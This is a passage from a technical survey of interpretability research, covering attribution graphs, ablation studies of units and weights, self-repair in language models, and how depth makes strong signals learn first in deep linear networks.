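Freezing attention leaves some decisions unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original method traces this to the earlier "Sally" but cannot explain why the model attended to it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into products of one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token. They found that the relevant heads responded to features for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed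 those features from the attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads. When the other heads' patterns were frozen, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect, probably because unfrozen heads compensate for the changes. Freezing attention can therefore overstate how much the model relies on particular heads. The improved method also has a drawback, because its attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear.

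### The graph for 36 + 59

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, reconstruction error and likely output. Its edges are the linear effects described above, and the edges entering a feature add up to that feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues then manually group nodes with similar roles.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has several parallel routes. In one, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum with low or moderate precision, for instance as about 92. Together, the routes activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

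The intermediate features are necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers. A feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the real model to the negative of their original activations. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the final-digit route but left the size estimates mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92.

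Such tests are less demanding than they appear. With attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge because both measure the same linear effect, so only the later effects are a real test. The researchers also usually tried intervening at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer.

A broader check across 20 prompts is more convincing. The researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than the size of its activation did. One layer after a change, the frozen model and the real model moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),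 but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a decision can depend on a feature staying off. In Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining an invented answer requires finding out why those features were inactive.

### How pruning makes a graph small

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along all possible paths is

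$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 60% of the output's input, the first feature has an influence of 0.3 through that path. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, keeps enough of the top ones to account for about 80% of the total, and then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Dropping nodes accounts for most of the reduction in edges, since a tenth of the nodes can have only about a hundredth of the connections.

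The table gives the results for one prompt, which asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains, with removed nodes counting as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness gives partial credit to influence that passes through error nodes, while a stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through one. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61. In the worst cases, almost nothing is traceable. In a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error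 nodes.

### What a small graph implies about concentration

The same decision gives a graph of 27 nodes at one threshold and 236 at another, so a picture with 27 nodes doesn't show that the model relied on 27 features. The change in node count between thresholds is more informative. If all nodes had equal influence, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% would add about a fifth more nodes. Here the number more than quadruples, so influence within this graph is uneven.

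That still doesn't show concentrated reliance, which has to be measured by ablation. The influence score uses absolute values, so two large effects both count as important even if they cancel out. It also counts the same influence repeatedly along a chain, because every node gets credit for what passes through it.

The features come from training that penalises activity, so the small number of active features is partly a result of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest, which means the researcher influences the graph's sparsity both in training and in pruning.

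*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) offers some evidence that small circuits can be found without learned features. It reports that ordinary MLP units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 of them are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. However, Ameisen and colleagues used their own measures and found that transcoders did substantially better than MLP units. Neither result rules out a role for the remaining units, as was also true of the sufficient sets of features described earlier.

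Learned features can also make reliance look more spread out than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active in only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. A model could therefore rely on one concept in all twelve cases while its graphs attribute the output to different features. Grouping the features by hand helps, but the result then depends on the researcher's judgement.

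These choices complicate any comparison between shallow and deep models. A cross-layer transcoder can merge repeated steps into one feature, so a graph may have far fewer steps than the model has layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The difference between 88 and 235 active features is not evidence about depth either, because the two transcoders differed in size, training data and sparsity penalty.

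### Weights that hold for every prompt

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They also note that other researchers found evidence that transformers represent numbers in a helix, which the graphs split into separate lookup features.

A more general description would use weights that do not depend on the prompt. For a source feature $i$ at layer $\ell_i$ and a target feature $j$ at a later layer $\ell_j$, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight

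$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} W_{dec}^{\,i,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{\,j} \Big\rangle.$$

This measures how closely what the source adds to the residual stream matches what activates the target. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the part of an edge that does not pass through attention. The product omits the part that passes through attention, because attention patterns vary from prompt to prompt.

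Raw virtual weights can be misleading because millions of features share a much smaller residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the problem in very small networks. In one arrangement, five features share two numbers, like five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each arrow has a weight of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The weights between different arrows, called interference weights, serve no purpose and exist only because five arrows cannot all be perpendicular in a plane. Real and interference weights can overlap in size, so discarding the small ones does not solve the problem. Olah and colleagues say the main reason for studying single prompts was to avoid this problem.

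In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature labelled "Say a game name" led to features with no clear relation to games. When 1,000 other features were checked across about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the extremely large positive weights joined features that were never active together.

The remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features occur together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

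$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on cases where the target is strongly active. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 2 but is active in only one in a thousand of the cases where the target is active, while another has a weight of 0.1 and is active in all of them. If every non-zero activation is 1, their TWERA values are 0.002 and 0.1, so the source with the smaller virtual weight ranks higher. If two features are never active together, their TWERA value is zero.

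For "Say a game name", this ranking kept the connections to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But it can promote connections with extremely small virtual weights if the features often occur together. Like the mean absolute score in the previous section, it ranks a source low if its effect is large but rare. It also handles inhibition badly. If a source always switches the target off, the two never occur together, so an important connection gets a score of zero.

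Restricting the features to one task avoids some of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

### How much interference a trained model contains

Whether a connection is interference depends on how removing it changes the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured this in a one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.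 Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

They scored each weight by its estimated effect on the output probabilities, a measure they found quite similar to simpler measures related to TWERA. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model had parameters.

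Turner and colleagues also measured how much the loss rises or falls when a single weight is removed, using a random sample of 7,765 weights. In this sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Measured by share, the benefit is highly concentrated, but 2.43% of all the virtual weights would still be about 8 million connections, nearly three times the original number of parameters. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that better filtering will not make the model much sparser and that progress requires a different choice of features.

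## Switching off units to see how many a network needs

Removing connections one at a time, as Turner and colleagues did, can miss the effect of removing many together. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested this joint effect by switching off larger and larger sets of hidden units and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Later studies removed units in a different order and looked for other kinds of damage.

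### Random units in three networks

Morcos and colleagues used three image classifiers. The deepest is a residual network, in which groups of layers add their results to a running total.

| Network | Images | Units per layer | Layers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512 | All |
| 11 layers, convolutional | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 64 to 512 | Last three |
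| 50 layers, residual | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 64 to 2,048 | Last three |

The researchers set units to zero one after another, in ten different random orders. Some of the networks had trained on partly or fully shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, so the researchers measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100%. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels, although the speed of the loss did not always match the proportion of labels shuffled. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result in the two smaller networks.

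The explanation Morcos and colleagues offer implies that a steep curve is a sign of reliance spread across many units rather than concentrated in a few. They suggest that a network that memorises has no general rule to apply, so it uses more of its capacity, and a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. If one network needs 10 of its 1,000 units and another needs 500, removing a unit at random has a 1% chance of hitting a necessary unit in the first and a 50% chance in the second. The second network therefore has the steeper curve, even though its reliance is less concentrated.

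The link with memorisation also appeared without shuffled labels. The researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another 192 CIFAR-10 models, covering 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When the researchers drew 48 of the settings at random and chose the one with the largest area, their choice was among the five best 83% of the time. Robustness to ablation could therefore help researchers choose training settings without a separate test set, at least on simple data.

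These experiments do not isolate the effect of depth. The number of layers did not vary within the set of 200 networks or within the set of 192. The three main networks had different numbers of layers, but they also differed in their data and width, and only the smallest had units switched off in every layer. Chance accuracy also differed, at 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on ImageNet, where a prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the network's top five.

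Removing units in random order also does not target the strongest ones first. Suppose the 11-layer network depended on just 10 of the 1,536 feature maps in its last three layers. Removing 1% of the maps at random would leave all ten in place about 90% of the time, whereas removing those ten first would destroy the network's performance before 1% of the maps were gone.

### How training changes the curve

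Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. In the MNIST networks it protected against ablation only up to the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can copy information into just enough units to withstand dropout, and then fails once ablation has removed all the copies.

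Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than those trained without it. Batch normalisation also makes much deeper networks trainable, so comparing an old shallow network without it to a newer deep one with it would mix the effects of depth and batch normalisation.

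### Selective units and single classes

Researchers had often studied units that respond strongly to one kind of image, on the assumption that such units matter most. Morcos and colleagues measured this class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

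A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much ablating it damaged the network. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so the more selective CIFAR-10 units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalisation also made units less selective while making the network more robust.

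Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which examined AlexNet and ResNet-18, two convolutional image classifiers. They agreed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy and that selectivity is a poor guide to that change, but they also measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

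In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when switched off. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some classes will show a large drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the same test on random mixtures of units and found smaller worst-class losses, so the specialisation was real. More selective units also tended to cause larger worst-class losses, which supports the older practice of studying selective units.

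They then removed units one after another, starting with those whose removal most hurt accuracy on a chosen class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. A network can therefore rely on a few units for each class but on many across the whole dataset, much like the ten-feature example at the start.

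The most important units were in different layers in different studies. Morcos and colleagues found that ablating early layers did more harm than ablating later ones in all three networks, and *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) also reports smaller effects in later layers. However, the strongest effects in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) came from two later layers, the 33rd and 46th. These results concern only layer position, and they differ too much to support a general rule about it.

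### Ranking units by their joint contribution

*Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) points out that ablating one unit at a time reveals almost nothing about how units work together. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) addressed this by applying the Shapley formula to hidden units. The payoff $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy when only the units in $S$ work normally and all others are held at their average activations.

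Ghorbani and Zou estimate each unit's score by removing units one by one in random orders. They stop each run once accuracy is so low that further removals hardly matter. They also use most of their samples on units whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain, and ignore the rest. Each shortcut reduces computation roughly tenfold.

They tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 feature maps:

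| Feature maps removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | About chance |
| 20 at random | Unchanged |

Thirty feature maps are less than 0.2% of the total. Random ablation would not reveal this dependence until it happened to remove some of them. More of the top 100 were in early layers, while the units that mattered most for particular classes were more common in later ones.

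The comparison with conductance shows how much the choice of ranking matters. Conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues developed, follows a unit's activation $a_j$ as the input moves from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to its actual value ($\alpha = 1$):

$$\text{conductance}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

A unit has high conductance if its activation changes along the path from the baseline to the input and the output responds to that change. All the other units work normally throughout, so conductance does not measure what would happen if some of them were missing. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove twice as many units to reduce Inception-v3 to chance when they ranked units by conductance as when they ranked them by Shapley value, with similar amounts of computation. A researcher using conductance alone would have concluded that the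 network's reliance was less concentrated.

Dropout did not remove the dependence on a few units. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify faces, once with dropout on its feature maps and once without. The dropout version was more robust, but removing its top 30 maps still destroyed its performance.

### Necessary units and sufficient units

If removing 30 units destroys a network's accuracy, those units are necessary, but they may be far from sufficient. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested sufficiency in the final layer, which scores each class by adding up weighted activations from the previous layer. In ResNet-50, 2,048 such activations are available for each ImageNet class.

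They kept the rest of the network and trained a second final layer with a penalty on its weights $\beta$:

$$R_\alpha(\beta) = (1-\alpha)\tfrac12\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1.$$

The first term discourages large weights, the second pushes many weights to exactly zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Using about 20 features per ImageNet class reduced accuracy only slightly. Wong and colleagues then compared the original (dense) layer with the sparse one, using only the features with the largest weights or only the remaining ones.

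| Task | Final layer | All features | Top features only | Without the top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top 10 | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, top 10 | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences, top 5 | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of sentences, top 5 | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Using only the top five features of the dense sentiment layer gave almost chance accuracy, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so a list of those features would have been a very misleading account of the layer's decisions. The sparse layer relied entirely on five features. Both layers received the same activations, so the difference in concentration came from how each had learned to combine them.

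The failure did not occur on every task. On one with ten kinds of places, the dense layer scored 83.6% with only its top ten features, 81.2% without them and 83.3% with all features, so either group alone was nearly enough. Weight size is also an imperfect way to rank features, and a better ranking might have found a more useful top five.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation has another weakness in language models, where later parts of the network can make up for a missing one, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

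Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, before any later component responds. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in that score and the change in the direct effect:

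$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. The researchers replace its output with what it produced on unrelated text, which reduces its direct effect to about zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. An ablation study would measure the head's contribution as 0.2, although the head added 0.5 in the intact model.

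Part of this repair involves no learned backup at all. As described earlier, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number that depends on its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

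If the original score is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3. Losing a direct effect of 0.5 then lowers the score by 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they consider the figure rough.

In another mechanism, a later unit normally cancels part of what an earlier component contributes. If a head adds 1 and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few units often accounted for much of this compensation, but they varied between prompts. For one head, no unit ranked among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

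Repair was usually incomplete, and sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. The amount of repair varied between heads and between tokens, so measures of concentration such as the Gini coefficient could be too high or too low. They would not change if ablation understated every component's effect by the same proportion. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the ranking of components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom hides them.

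Self-repair is a particular problem when comparing networks of different depths. A deeper network has more later components that could compensate for an ablation, so it might lose less performance than a shallow one even if both relied equally on the ablated part. Researchers can check for this by freezing the later components and comparing the result with an ordinary ablation.

### Removing the top-ranked units first

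In recent studies of language models, researchers first switch off the units they expect to matter most. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a short text and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked units to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 10 is equivalent to choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens.

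In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. Removing three units from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from about 10 to $6 \times 10^{21}$. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* mentions an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside a 72-billion-parameter model, but that model's perplexity rose only about 2,000-fold.

Performance also collapsed only when all the critical units were removed together. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, removing any one of four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million, a dependence that ablating units one at a time would have missed.

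*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in models that process both images and text. In one 32-layer model, two of the critical units were in the second layer and two were in the second-to-last. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. The critical units that Qin and colleagues found were also mostly in the outer layers.

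A few units probably do less of the models' ordinary work than these collapses suggest. The ranking favours units with large activations, and zero ablation can itself damage the later layers (the section on enormous activations returns to this). Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not merely outliers in scale, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but does not show that the activations were of ordinary size.

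The number of critical units showed no steady trend with model size. In the Llama-3 family it was 4, 4, 5 and 7 for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 it was 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3 for models from 0.5 to 72 billion. The method removes units in ranked order, so the 45 may include many that made no difference. Parameter count depends on both depth and width, so even a clear trend would not have shown the effect of depth alone.

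In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing depths. They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the same data, along with the much smaller LeNet-5. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results concern connections, not whole units. They sorted each network's weights by absolute size, divided them into ten equal groups and changed one group at a time.

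The size of the change could differ between networks, which makes the raw accuracy losses hard to compare. A fairer measure divides the loss from changing the largest tenth of the weights by the summed losses from all ten groups. The table shows this share, calculated from the published figures for changes of a fixed amount. It leaves out proportional changes because they alter large weights more by design.

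| Change to each weight | Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 37% |
| Fixed amount subtracted | CIFAR-10 | 41% | 41% |
| Fixed amount added | Mini-ImageNet | 37% | 38% |
| Fixed amount subtracted | Mini-ImageNet | 16% | 44% |

The deeper network was less concentrated in one comparison, about equal in two and much more concentrated in the last. The last result deserves caution because three of ResNet-18's groups have exactly the same loss, 21.37 points. Chen and colleagues give no estimates of random variation, and ResNet-50 is also wider than ResNet-18, so the table is not good evidence that depth concentrates reliance on large weights.

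Chen and colleagues also permanently removed the largest tenth of the weights and retrained what was left. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance, while LeNet-5 remained above it. This fits the idea that deeper networks rely more on their largest weights, but LeNet-5 differs from the ResNets in much more than depth. The ResNets may also have failed to recover because they had lost capacity, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When narrower bands within that top tenth were removed, the ResNets recovered almost fully, except when the band was around the top 0.1%.

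## Why added layers let strong signals grow first

Like most of the networks compared so far, Chen and colleagues' ResNets differed in width as well as depth, which makes the effect of depth hard to isolate. Deep linear networks avoid this problem. They have several layers of weights but no nonlinear step, so the output is always a weighted sum of the inputs. If the hidden layers are wide enough, adding layers changes how the network learns but not what it can compute, and the effect of depth follows from a short calculation.

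### One signal and N weights

Take a network with one input, one output and $N$ layers of a single weight each. It multiplies its input by $s = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_N$, the strength of the signal. If the data call for a strength of $s^*$, the squared error is $\tfrac12(s^* - s)^2$. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, at a speed equal to the slope of the error:

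$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (s^* - s)\prod_{j \neq i} a_j.$$

Weights that start equal stay equal, so each one is $s^{1/N}$ and the product of the other $N-1$ weights is $s^{1-1/N}$. A small change in one weight changes $s$ by that same product. Adding up the contributions of all $N$ weights gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = N \cdot s^{1-1/N} \cdot s^{1-1/N}(s^* - s) = N s^{2-2/N}(s^* - s).$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The bracket is the remaining error, which shrinks near the target and so slows learning. The factor $N$ speeds up every signal equally, so it doesn't affect which one is ahead.

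A signal's growth factor is a power of its size $s$, and that power rises with the number of layers. With one layer the factor is $s^0 = 1$, so size has no effect on growth. With two layers it is $s$, with three it is $s^{4/3}$, and with very many it approaches $s^2$. If one signal is ten times as large as another, its growth factor is 10 times as large with two layers, about 22 times with three and nearly 100 times with very many. Size matters more in deep networks because each weight affects the output only through the other weights. If those are small, the weight gets a small gradient, and any change to it has little effect on the output, so the signal's size affects its growth twice.

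Suppose two signals, each with its own chain of weights, have targets of 2 and 1, and both start at 0.01. The table shows the moment when the strong signal reaches 1.8 (90% of its target) and the time each signal takes to reach 90% of its own target.

| Layers | Weak signal, as share of its target | Strong signal's share of total strength | Time for strong signal | Time for weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
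| 1 | 90% | 67% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 86% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 96% | 2.3 | 4.6 |

With one layer, the gaps between the two signals and their targets shrink by the same proportion, so the signals approach their targets together. With two layers, the ratio $s/(s^*-s)$ grows by a factor of $e^{2s^*t}$. For the strong signal to reach 90% of its target, this ratio must rise from about 0.005 to 9, a factor of about 1,790. The weak signal's target is half as large, so in the same time its ratio grows only by the square root of that factor, about 42, from 0.0101 to 0.43. Its strength is then 0.30.

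Both signals eventually reach their targets at every depth, and the strong signal's share then returns to 67%. The extra concentration lasts only if training stops early or the data don't determine a unique solution.

### When the lead becomes permanent

Early stopping has to happen after the strong signals have grown and before the weak ones catch up. For products of matrices, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) examines how long this window lasts and how small the starting weights must be.

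The data leave the solution undetermined when several solutions fit them equally well. Suppose every training example has the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the correct output is 5. A network that computes $p x_1 + q x_2$ fits the data whenever $2p + q = 5$, so $p=2, q=1$ works and so does $p=2.5, q=0$. Let $p$ and $q$ each be a product of $N$ weights that starts at 0.01. Both respond to the same error, but $p$ gets twice the gradient because its input is twice as large. Dividing one growth equation by the other gives

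$$\frac{dq}{dp} = \frac12\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{2-2/N}.$$

Solving this up to the point where the error is zero gives the final network:

| Layers | Final $p$ | Final $q$ | Share of the output that comes from $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.42 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 3 | 2.47 | 0.05 | 99% |

Adding layers has made the network rely more on its stronger input, and further training won't change this because no error remains. Since the network is linear, the last column also equals gradient times input with a baseline of zero.

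Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, solved the general version of this problem. With three or more layers, the weaker signal cannot grow past a fixed limit, however large the stronger one becomes, and the limit is lower in deeper networks. In the three-layer example, the limit is 0.08, eight times the starting value. With two layers there is no limit, but a smaller starting value has a similar effect. Starting at 0.0001 would leave $q$ at about 0.016.

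### Many signals at once

A linear network with many inputs and outputs multiplies its input by a matrix $W = W_N \cdots W_1$. The singular value decomposition writes $W$ as a sum of separate channels, each responding to one pattern across the inputs and producing one pattern across the outputs. A channel's strength is its singular value, $\sigma$, and the rank of $W$ is the number of channels with non-zero strength. A "signal" is now a pattern that can involve every input, so conclusions about signals do not necessarily apply to individual features.

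Saxe and colleagues showed that each channel follows the growth equation independently if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights keep the channels apart. With one hidden layer, a channel's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its target. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, and so did a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

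Arora and colleagues extended the equation to other loss functions $\ell$:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\,(\sigma_r^2)^{1-1/N}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top \big\rangle,$$

where $v_r$ and $u_r$ are the channel's input and output patterns. The angle brackets measure how much the loss would change if that channel became stronger. The power of $\sigma$ is the same as before.

They tested the prediction on matrix completion, in which a network is given some entries of a table and fills in the rest. The tables had 100 rows and 100 columns and a rank of 5 or 10. When the network had few entries, many tables fitted the data, and networks with three or four layers produced lower-rank and more accurate solutions than those with two. Four layers gave almost the same results as three. With enough entries to determine the full table, networks of all three depths recovered it. Depth therefore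 mattered only when many solutions fitted the data, as in the example with two inputs.

Adding layers doesn't always change the kind of solution a network learns. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work on standard linear networks with a single output, trained to separate two classes. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent on these networks approaches the same kind of solution with any number of layers.

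### How small the start has to be

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, call learning incremental if one signal is nearly complete before the next has changed much. Their definition leaves the two thresholds open. Taking 90% for the stronger signal and 10% for the weaker one, the growth equation gives the largest starting value that still produces incremental learning:

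| Targets | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 and 1 | about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.00009 |

In general, as the targets get closer together, the starting values required for incremental learning shrink exponentially with two layers but only polynomially with three or more. Gissin and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is possible with two layers but hard to see in practice, and that it is much easier to get with three. In the matrix-completion experiments, too, smaller starting values lowered the rank of the two-layer solutions but made no visible difference to the deeper ones.

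The theory also assumes a balanced start, meaning that neighbouring layers satisfy $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$. Weights close to zero satisfy this approximately, but according to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), there is no reason to expect it in standard networks with practical starting weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, includes a case where even a balanced start with separate channels fails to produce learning in order of strength.

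The order also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, which makes all singular values grow together. With targets of 2 and 1, the weak signal would be fully learned when the strong one was only half learned. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) identifies a separate effect of depth specific to sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The finding that strong signals grow first therefore applies to ordinary gradient descent from small weights and shouldn't be attributed to depth alone.

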